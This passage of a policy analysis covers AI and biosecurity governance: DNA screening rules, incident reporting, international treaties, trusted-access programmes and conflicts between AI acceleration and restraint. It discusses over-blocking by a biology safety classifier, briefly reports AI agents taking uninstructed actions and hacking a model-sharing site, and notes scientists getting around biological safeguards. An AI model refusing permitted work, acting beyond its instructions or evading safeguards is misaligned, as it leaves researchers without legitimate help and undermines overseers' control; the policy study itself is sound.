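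AI politics did not end screening. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the screening framework that had come from it stayed in place. On 5 May 2025 he signed a separate order on biological research, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. His administration's replacement came in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and has stronger checks and penalties.

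Mehta and Hopkins attribute screening's political momentum to biosecurity incidents, industry's wish for binding rules, and support from both parties on national security grounds. Screening had this support regardless of the AI order, but developers' duty to report safety tests to the government had too little support to survive the order's revocation. CAISI survived under a new name, although Congress had not written its responsibilities into law.

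The long delay is a better argument against relying on executive orders than against linking AI and biology. By then the government had moved screening into an order that covered only biology, alongside the dispute over gain-of-function research, and it still missed the deadline. The reason for the delay is unclear, and we can't tell from one case what would have happened to a framework never connected to AI. The new policy also rests on executive authority, and NTI warns that a future administration could revise it.

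An act of Congress would last longer, but a single act covering AI and biology would be harder to pass. The Great American AI Act combined many AI provisions, and most Democrats thought the one that would have overridden state laws was too broad. That dispute nearly ended the bill's chances in this Congress, and its sponsors have tried to pass other parts separately. In a joint law, a fight over AI companies' liability could similarly block a DNA screening rule that both parties support.

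The case for one law is that separate laws leave gaps. In Europe, a genome model probably falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while a biotechnology law may cover only physical products. One law could also set a single definition of a dangerous biological capability.

Separate laws can get most of this benefit if they contain a few matching provisions. The AI law would require developers to warn NIST, a duty they do not have now, and the biology law would require NIST to act on the warnings. Both would refer to a definition that NIST maintains, so repealing one law would not leave the other without a definition. Congress could review both laws on the same date, which would make it easier to notice a risk that neither covers.

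### Four other approaches

No jurisdiction in the table has put AI models and DNA orders under one law.

| Jurisdiction | AI rules relevant to biological risk | Biological rules | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Proposed Biotech Act, with new biosecurity safeguards | AI duties apply; Biotech Act still a proposal |
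| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Screening guidance from 2024 | Ministers considering a screening law; no sign of a frontier AI bill |
| China | 2023 measures on generative AI; voluntary grading of AI risks | Biosecurity Law | In force, but separate from the AI rules |
| US states | Frontier AI laws in California and New York | Mostly left to federal policy; screening bill in California | California's AI law in force; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |

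The EU is trying to strengthen biosecurity through a law designed to help industry. The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025, mainly because Europe has had trouble turning research into products. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* says the act would combine faster procedures with new biosecurity safeguards. Mehta and Hopkins include the EU among the places with a screening initiative parallel to the American one. Putting safeguards in a popular industrial bill may help them pass, but they have to wait for agreement on the rest of the bill, including clinical trials and funding.

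That agreement may take some time. The proposal consists of a directive and a much larger regulation. According to The National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026), the position that EU governments agreed in June 2026 covers only the directive, which deals with genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. In October, a committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the regulation. All the parties there broadly supported its aims, but OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austria's regional governments had objected to giving the Commission ever more powers. A joint EU regulator for AI and biology would face a stronger version of the same objection.

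The UK has the strongest testing body of the four but little binding law. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers might amend existing laws to require screening, or introduce new legislation on biological weapons. They were also considering whether to intervene when AI companies form partnerships with academic institutions that hold large genomic datasets. A rule on these partnerships would govern AI and biological risks jointly, because it would apply to AI companies based on the biological data they get. The government has meanwhile disbanded its technology department, and the reorganisation may make it harder to agree who should write such a rule.

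China's Biosecurity Law, in effect since April 2021, covers laboratories, biotechnology research, human genetic material and bioterrorism, and divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. China regulates AI separately. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that the 2023 measures on generative AI focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. A voluntary framework from September 2025 grades AI risks, including misuse of knowledge about biological weapons. A Chinese biological AI model could therefore have one risk grade while the research that uses it has another, with no obvious way to reconcile them.

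Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Differences between state laws matter less for these rules than for DNA screening, because a frontier developer can publish one document that satisfies several states and can't easily avoid a market as large as California.

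### Who must be told when something goes wrong

Warning signs of biological misuse may be spread across several organisations. Suppose an AI developer closes an account because its user seems to want help with a dangerous pathogen. The same person then orders DNA, and the supplier cannot confirm where they work. Later they send a contract laboratory a sample that does not match its paperwork. None of these events proves a crime, but together they would justify an urgent investigation.

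The table shows who must be told under American rules, assuming that the new screening policy is fully in force.

| Organisation | What it sees | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Conversations, account and payment details | Usually nobody, if no harm has occurred |
| DNA supplier and its screener | The sequence, the customer's name and address | Federal authorities such as the FBI, if the federal policy covers the order |
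| Laboratory | Samples, paperwork and results | The institution and funding agency if federally funded work may have become dangerous; the Select Agent Program if a listed agent is lost, stolen or released |

The AI developer has the weakest duty even though it may see the first sign. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days. For misuse by a person, the definition generally requires actual harm, so the closed account would not count. This limit is sensible for compiling public safety statistics, but it makes the reports poorly suited to preventing an attack.

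New federal guidance has a similar gap. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In what the agencies call a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A person who deliberately uses an AI model to plan a biological attack fits neither definition, since the model is not under attack and is doing what its user asked.

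The definition of a control incident does cover the unusual case of a laboratory's AI agent ordering DNA that nobody asked for, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If the order were flagged, the screener would report it to the FBI, whose investigators might start looking for a human culprit. The organisation running the agent could explain what had happened, but in their guidance the agencies ask it to tell only CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Unless one of them contacted the FBI, investigators could spend days on the wrong explanation.

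NIST may fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other harmful actions by AI systems. NIST also plans to study how organisations should share technical evidence. It will set the deadlines and procedures for reports from DNA screeners too, so it could make the two systems compatible from the start.

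The simplest arrangement would be to send all reports of suspected deliberate misuse to one desk at the FBI. Screeners already have to report there, and investigators can legally demand records that companies could not give one another. Each report would identify the person or account, briefly describe the concern and list the records the organisation had kept. The desk could then match the closed account with the DNA order and ask the laboratory to hold the sample. It would need biologists and AI specialists on call, because an agent without their training could easily misread evidence from either field.

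AI developers should have to report a case only after a trained person has reviewed it and found specific grounds to suspect intended harm. Automatic reports would overwhelm investigators with false alarms like those from Anthropic's search of its contractors' messages. Many of the people named in such reports would be scientists with legitimate reasons for their questions. The law should therefore limit how long the FBI keeps unconfirmed reports and stop agencies from using them to decide on grants or visas.

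After an accident that may have exposed someone to a pathogen, the laboratory should call the public-health authorities immediately, without waiting for anyone to decide whether a crime has occurred. If an AI agent designed or ran the experiment, its developer should then give the agent's records to the laboratory and the health authorities, because the records may show what the person handled.

Companies should report technical failures to NIST without naming users or customers. If someone evades a model's safeguards, CAISI needs to know how. If a redesigned sequence gets past a screener, the screening team needs to know, and CAISI should check whether other models can produce similar ones. These reports should include near-misses, which are much more common than disasters. Companies will probably be more willing to admit near-misses if NIST cannot use the reports to punish them. They may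 also hesitate if they believe CAISI passes what it learns to political officials, so its independence matters for incident reporting as well as for testing.

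## Coordinating rules between countries

People can evade one country's rules because both DNA and AI models cross borders. A customer refused by one DNA supplier can order from a company in another country. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the world's suppliers, so a determined buyer has many places to try. AI models cross borders even more easily than DNA. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith points out that people share model weights on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and that many laboratories abroad have not committed to the same safeguards as OpenAI and Anthropic.

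Synthetic DNA is a physical product, so an importing country can penalise the buyer or shut the foreign seller out of its market. It has no comparable way to stop people from downloading model weights, so a rule on open-weight models has to bind the developer before release. For frontier models, that might take agreement among only a few countries, but rules for biological models would need agreement among many more, since RAND found leading tools in 24 countries.

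Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, found a messy collection of overlapping biotechnology treaties, organisations and networks, but no integrated global framework. The table compares the routes to coordination that matter most for AI.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who checks compliance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 states | No inspectors; states can complain to the UN Security Council | Cheating is hard to prove |
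| WHO pandemic agreement | States that ratify it, once it takes effect | No inspectors | Unsettled terms for sharing pathogen data; the US is outside |
| Technical standards | Companies that choose to adopt them | Auditors or customers, if they ask | Nobody has to adopt them |
| Market-access rules | Foreign suppliers that want customers in the regulating country | That country's testers | Suppliers that sell only elsewhere |
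| US–China dialogue | Nobody so far | Nobody | No firm commitment on biology |

### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 states parties, according to The Washington Times (2025). It bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful purpose, including those designed with the help of AI. The convention binds governments, and it applies to AI developers and DNA suppliers only through the national laws that governments pass to carry it out.

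The convention also lacks a formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it but kept a secret weapons programme. Patrick and Barton write that an anthrax outbreak at one of the programme's illicit plants killed seventy people in 1979. They also cite a US assessment that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

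Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. It is hard to know how much the convention deserves, because many strategists thought such weapons had little military value.

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, and its last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft in formal or informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates the progress because the group works by consensus, so one country can block the report, and if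 the report is not adopted, no country has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

Even a successful report would not create inspections. The draft would set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, and in August the US delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The proposal for a new body of science advisers is more useful for AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes progress on having that body report every year. At present the main decisions wait for review conferences, and the one after next year's is in 2032, a long wait when new AI models appear every few months.

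The most persistent dispute is over transfers. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether to refuse a sale that could contribute to weapons, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. Managed access to biological AI models would cause the same dispute, because scientists in one country would depend on someone in another to grant them access.

Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Guthrie has heard individual delegates quietly suggest moving to a different forum, and he considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The protocol might be easier to build on, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, and AI is most likely to matter earlier, while someone is developing them.

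### The proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saw the speech as a political opening because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

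Little has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a long-standing observer of the treaty meetings, found no published plan behind the speech. At a side event in Geneva that December, a senior US official suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification again at the end but did not connect it to AI. When the working group met in August 2026, the only working paper submitted beforehand came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

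Some of the official's suggestions are sensible. Members already exchange declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, and software could translate these and compare them with published research. It could also help small delegations that don't have the staff to read them all. But software cannot show what happens inside a closed laboratory. For now, AI could help choose what to inspect, though the convention has no inspectors. A country that the software flagged would ask who had trained it and on what data, and would probably reject the finding if a rival had built it. The US speakers sidestepped such questions at the side event.

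### Pathogen data and the pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part, access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, to an annex. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they have settled the annex.

Under the intended bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to vaccines, treatments and tests. During a pandemic emergency, the target is for them to provide 20% of their production as they make it and donate at least half of that share. Poorer countries want firm guarantees because they got vaccines late during COVID-19, even though they had shared data early.

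AI makes this bargain harder to enforce. A company can benefit from a sequence without receiving a sample, and when a model is trained on sequences from a hundred countries, its output does not show which countries' sequences contributed to a particular vaccine design. Many developing countries therefore want people who use the shared databases to identify themselves and accept terms. Biosecurity specialists also want users to identify themselves, but to keep the most dangerous data away from people who might misuse it. A single registration could serve both purposes.

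Benefit-sharing and data controls conflict over the most sensitive data. Benefit-sharing depends on fast, wide release, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict data on what makes a virus spread or cause disease. For example, a laboratory in West Africa might send samples of a new virus abroad, where researchers measure the effects of its mutations. If the laboratory's own scientists then fail the access checks for the results, their government will have a good reason not to send samples next time. Any international system of data controls should therefore guarantee the country that supplied the samples access to the results.

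The United States has left the WHO, so the agreement will not bind the country that has much of the relevant data and many of the leading AI companies. Goldsmith also warns that without American money and leadership, the WHO may be less able to monitor outbreaks and press countries to share data.

### Standards and market access

Companies can adopt a technical standard without waiting for a treaty. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for makers of synthetic genes that includes biosecurity screening, and Mehta and Hopkins recommend that the United States align its rules with ISO's. With a common standard, suppliers would not have to run a different system for each country, and governments with few specialists could copy it.

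ISO standards take years to revise, but screeners may have to respond to a new AI design tool within weeks. The standard should therefore cover the stable parts of screening, such as verifying customers, keeping records and updating software. Technical bodies like NIST can then change the test sequences as often as necessary.

NTI is working on a standard that connects AI tools directly to DNA suppliers. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes a format for metadata that would accompany an AI-generated sequence and help the supplier understand an order unlike anything in nature. The metadata could speed up legitimate orders considerably. It would do less to stop someone with bad intentions, who could delete or fake it, so suppliers should not treat it as proof that an order is safe.

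Someone still has to enforce the standards. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, with little diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would have to pass American tests to sell in the United States. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have parallel initiatives, and each large market that required similar checks would leave suppliers that don't screen with fewer places to sell.

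If an American rule requires foreign companies to screen only the orders they ship to the United States, they can still fill dangerous orders from other countries without screening them. Requiring them to screen every order would close this gap, but other governments may resent an American rule that covers sales outside the United States. Countries could reduce this resentment by accepting one another's tests. The rule would still not reach a supplier that sells only in its home region, and only that supplier's own government could require it to screen orders.

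Market access works less well for open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away has no sales to lose unless it also sells other services in the country making the rule.

### What the joint forums have agreed

Experts from rival countries have agreed on more than their governments have. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of an unofficial dialogue on military AI between American, Chinese and other participants. Its 20 recommendations are endorsed by organisations in the United States, China, Russia and India, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre.

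The recommendations cover both frontier models and biological AI models, but only dangers that could have a global impact. Governments should test models against capability thresholds and examine each model both alone and working with other AI models, robots and tools. Testers should avoid making anything dangerous in a laboratory just to prove that a risk is real. The recommendations also include DNA screening, expert support for the Biological Weapons Convention, and an official contact point in each country for technical questions about AI and biology.

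The agreement on open-weight models is weaker. Governments should "consider whether and how" to limit access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. This wording commits nobody to a limit, but it is notable that Chinese organisations accepted it, given that many Chinese developers release their weights.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It has two working groups, one on biological design tools and one on new developments and evaluations. The forum's 2025 statement calls for governance mechanisms and technical guardrails without specifying them. At least five organisations with members in the forum also endorsed INHR's recommendations. The members and endorsers do agree, but they form a fairly small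 circle of people who already know one another.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The dialogues have continued, with a London statement in April 2026. The Beijing principle is a good one for developers to share, but they would need a common test for "substantially" to apply it, and companies' thresholds still differ.

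### Whether biology is the easiest subject for rivals

Goldsmith calls the combination of AI and biology a rare opportunity for the United States and China to cooperate. Neither country gains if a terrorist uses an open-weight model to start a pandemic, and neither could be sure of keeping the disease out. Cooperating against this threat also doesn't require either country to slow its AI companies. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) takes the opposite view, describing calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

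The governments' own talks offer some support to each. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety in May 2026. At their September summit they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Biology is a possible subject but not a firm commitment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future discussions could address the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

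The part of the US-China dialogue closest to practical use is a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect each country to notify the other of serious incidents, probably starting with AI agents that break into computer networks. One of them, Paul Triolo, notes that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents. The same problem exists in biology, where an American AI developer that closes a suspicious user's account usually has no duty to tell the US government, and without a report the government would have nothing to pass on to Beijing.

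American research rules are also evidence against the claim. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research bars federal funding for certain computational work if an "entity of concern" takes part. President Trump's May 2025 order, which led to the policy, named China as an example of a country of concern. If the government lists China, a federally funded American university might be unable to work with a Chinese one on redesigning proteins to find weaknesses in screening software. Research of this kind led to the fixes that screening companies released in 2025.

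Countries also have a history of accusing each other over biology that they don't have over AI. Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" in his UN speech, and Russia wants the convention's members to declare their military laboratories abroad. In August the US delegation proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, from the working group's report. China would not accept any verb weaker than "acknowledge". INHR had praised the same guidelines as a useful precedent in recommendations that Johns Hopkins and others endorsed.

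Biology therefore looks like the easiest subject for experts, but not for governments. Cooperation is most realistic where each country can act at home against terrorists and criminals, without opening its laboratories or sharing pathogen data. For example, the United States and China could both require their DNA suppliers to screen orders, and name the contact points that INHR recommends. If a Chinese screener found that a new AI tool could produce sequences its software missed, it could warn the American contact without revealing anything about Chinese research. The July policy restricts research funding, so it would not obviously prevent such a warning. The United States could also exempt joint tests of screening software from the policy, provided that the tests are done only on computers and use only harmless proteins.

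## Resolving conflicts between the two agendas

Even if every government adopted the same rules, people within each country would still disagree about what the rules should achieve. Some want AI to speed up biology, and others want AI companies to slow down. A filter that stops an attacker may also stop a vaccine researcher. Agencies that spend money on one risk have less for the others, and a requirement that a large company can easily meet may be more than a start-up can afford. Good design can reduce these conflicts, but some trade-offs will still have to be made.

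### Speed and restraint

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it with the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers, AI agents and robotic laboratories on one platform, and lists biotechnology among six priority fields. The mission ended its first year with 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have added $2.5 billion, partly as computing and access to models.

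People who want speed can point to how unproductive drug research has become. The Belfer Center notes that the number of approved drugs per $1 billion of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012, which is roughly a hundredfold fall overall. If AI could reverse even part of that decline, every year of delay would harm patients. The Belfer Center also considers overreaching regulation a national security risk, because it could cause the United States to lose its lead.

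Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the national security argument. He argues that a lead in AI doesn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards to get ahead therefore gives up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. He also argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability discourages investment.

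But if AI abilities spread that quickly, the effect of one country's restraint does not last either. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, by an anonymous biologist, argues that American limits would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year because of Chinese models. That may be right, but a delay of several months is useful if DNA screeners and public-health agencies spend it preparing, and much less useful otherwise.

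It is also unclear how much a short delay would slow medical progress. As of April 2026, no drug that AI had fully discovered or designed had passed phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that many aspects of faster drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific ability. The anonymous biologist, who disagrees with Anthropic about most things, also thinks that slow experiments on living systems hold medicine back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If they are right, holding a model back for a few weeks of review would add little to the years that trials take.

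The biologist concludes instead that if biology advances gradually, its dangers should too, so governments can wait for evidence and respond to it. The biologist adds that anyone who wants strong regulation should have to show that a technology is unusually dangerous, and recalls that the United States once classified cryptography as a munition. The argument for waiting is good for most AI risks but weaker for an engineered pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself.

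In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), Lu and Lewis raise a different objection, that this debate sidelines policies to produce the benefits of biological AI. They argue that calling the technology "dual-use" makes policymakers weigh total risks against total benefits, and so aim to prevent the worst misuse while obstructing as little as possible. Companies have too little incentive to develop new antibiotics or treatments for extremely rare diseases, so leaving them alone will not produce either. Lu and Lewis want public investment in such areas, ambitious data projects, training that combines biology and computing, and a way for the public to help decide on hard trade-offs.

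Lu and Lewis argue their case without measuring whether worry about misuse has displaced anything, and their article predates the Genesis Mission. The mission's $5 billion from federal agencies is several hundred times CAISI's annual budget, although the mission covers much more than biology and the money may be spread over several years. In the United States at least, acceleration is not short of government support. Lu and Lewis still have a point about where that support goes, because the executive order calls for progress on national challenges but does not require any of the money to go to diseases that the market neglects.

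The order also leaves a gap in biosecurity. It requires strict vetting of users and strong cybersecurity but does not mention a biosecurity review. The mission's annual report must cover scientific advances, publications and partnerships, but it need not mention misuse.

A narrow review would reduce the conflict. Congress could require one for Genesis projects that train models to predict or change what makes a pathogen dangerous, or that let AI agents direct robots capable of making one. The mission would pay for the reviewers, who would have a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days. Other projects would go ahead without review, including most of the work under an agreement described in ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. The partners plan to build open data for predicting how cells respond to interventions, and the Energy Department and Biohub are each contributing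 at least $500 million over five years. The mission's annual report could include how many projects were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they changed, which would give both sides some evidence on whether the review was too slow or too weak.

### Safeguards and the people they block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a safety classifier detected biology, it sent the question to a less capable model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers quickly objected.

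Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision on the grounds that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. The company says precision is difficult because legitimate research can involve dangerous material, and a skilled attacker can describe a dangerous project in the same terms. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

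In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and found in its own tests that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. The company therefore concluded that most of its original blocks had been unnecessary. The figure does not show how many of the remaining blocks affect legitimate users, or how many more harmful requests now get through. Ordinary health and coursework questions benefited most. Fable 5 still rerouted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

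A simple calculation shows why a careful company might block so much. Let p be the chance that the person asking intends harm, H the expected extra harm from helping such a person, and B the benefit of helping a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is a million times B, the company should block a request when more than about one in a million of the people making it are malicious. No classifier that sees only the question can rule out malice in a virologist's request with that much confidence. But if one in 100,000 people who ask is malicious, and vetting turns away 99 of every 100 malicious people while accepting nearly everyone else, then about one in ten million approved users is malicious and the company should answer.

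These numbers are invented, and the result depends largely on the choice of H. A company that assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify refusing anything. H should therefore include only the harm the model adds beyond what other tools already make possible, which the company can estimate with uplift tests. The calculation does show that vetting users can achieve something that improving the filter cannot.

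Several companies now offer trusted access, which relaxes safeguards for approved users:

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Select enterprise customers | A model for life sciences research |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a biology purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biological work |
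| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Groups working on outbreak detection, preparedness, vaccines and similar defences | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through an API |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits the need for such programmes, saying that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research. The biodefence programme is the most useful of the four for a joint agenda, because public-health teams often have the least money and the most urgent need. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* covers epidemic modelling and biosurveillance as well as medicines. OpenAI also offered federal agencies early access when the programme started in May 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind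 Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

Trusted access, like other identity checks, can admit a genuine scientist who is also a threat. Anthropic's September 2026 report on working scientists who got around its biological safeguards reached no conclusion about their intentions. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An access scheme therefore needs to monitor what approved users do as well as check who they are.

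Restricting access by country is a cruder way to deal with state programmes. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models suspended access for all foreign nationals. According to ERP Today, the government was worried about cybersecurity, but the order also cut off biologists abroad. They lost little with Fable 5, which already refused their professional questions. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, and it stayed restricted to approved American organisations even after HLTH (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had restored access. A foreign laboratory facing an outbreak would have had no obvious way to apply for access, even if its own government vouched for it.

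Developers could reduce the conflict by letting users apply for access whenever they block a field of biology. Applicants would get a decision by a set date, a reason for any refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company. National public-health agencies could vouch for foreign laboratories, and approval could be faster during an outbreak. Developers should also publish both the share of harmful requests that their model answered and the share of legitimate requests that it refused in an outside test such as SecureBio's BioTIER.

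### What each agenda neglects

An AI agenda that concentrates on bioweapons may neglect more immediate dangers. Abiri puts cyberattacks and mass misinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term and loss of control over AI in the long term. The events of 2026 fit the first part of that order. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. He feared what a more capable system might do, and his argument did not depend on biological weapons.

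People who put biology first can answer that a pandemic could kill far more people than most other misuses of AI. They can also argue that work on biology helps reduce other AI risks. A developer that protects its model weights from bioterrorists also protects them from hackers, and an auditor with a legal right to see biological test results could use the same right to see the results of tests for deception.

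The leading companies do not appear to have narrowed their policies to biology. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as biological and similar weapons. The framework Anthropic proposed to governments in June covers biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. But a list of risks does not show how a company divides its staff and money between them. Both frameworks concentrate on severe dangers, and neither includes harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination or lost jobs, among its headline categories.

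Biosecurity faces the same problem in reverse, because a programme built around AI could reduce the chance that a chatbot helps a terrorist while neglecting natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes. The Belfer Center says that public-health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends monitoring wastewater and air, including in rural areas, and approving tests that read all the genetic material in a sample rather than looking for one particular pathogen.

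AI can improve some of these defences. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You argues that AI's use in biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threat. He worked on the 2010 DNA screening guidance for the FBI, and recalls that the group knew more about dangerous sequences than about customers' intentions, which it did much less to address. He would now invite experts in logistics and in how vendors deal with customers, who might recognise suspicious buying patterns that a virologist would miss. Software could then search for those patterns across many orders.

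The federal government pays for some defensive work of this kind. ExecutiveGov describes a Department of Homeland Security prize of up to $999,990 for algorithms that detect biological threats in environmental genetic data. The prize is small compared with the $500 million the Energy Department plans to spend on fundamental cell research, though this comparison leaves out the rest of the government's biodefence budget.

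Competition for money could make the distortion worse. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if he is right about the first year, the pressure to divert funds will continue. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. If the mission keeps growing faster than its budget, agencies will have to take money from other programs, and routine disease surveillance could lose funding because it has few powerful defenders.

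Two budget rules would help. The first is to use public-health budgets to pay for measures that work against any outbreak, and to protect that money from AI programmes. If a proposal for wastewater monitoring has to mention AI to get funded, the budget is already distorted. The second is to reserve part of an AI testing body's budget for dangers other than biology, and to publish how much it spends on each danger. The right share is a matter of judgement and should change with the evidence. Publishing the figures would let Congress notice if biology had crowded out other testing, or if a year of alarming cyberattacks had left nobody to test for biological risk.

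### Who can afford to comply

Many safeguards cost about the same for small and large organisations. If the necessary controls cost $100,000 a year, they would take up 10% of a laboratory's $1 million budget but only 0.01% of a company's $1 billion budget.

OpenAI's terms for trusted access show what such controls involve. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation declares that it has:

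- policies on misconduct and a way to report it, for example anonymously;
- controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and separate people for sensitive roles;
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

An organisation with access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover OpenAI's losses from claims by others if someone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund and change the terms after reasonable notice. A drug company already has staff to handle these obligations, but a start-up with five employees cannot easily separate their duties, and a claim for damages could bankrupt it.

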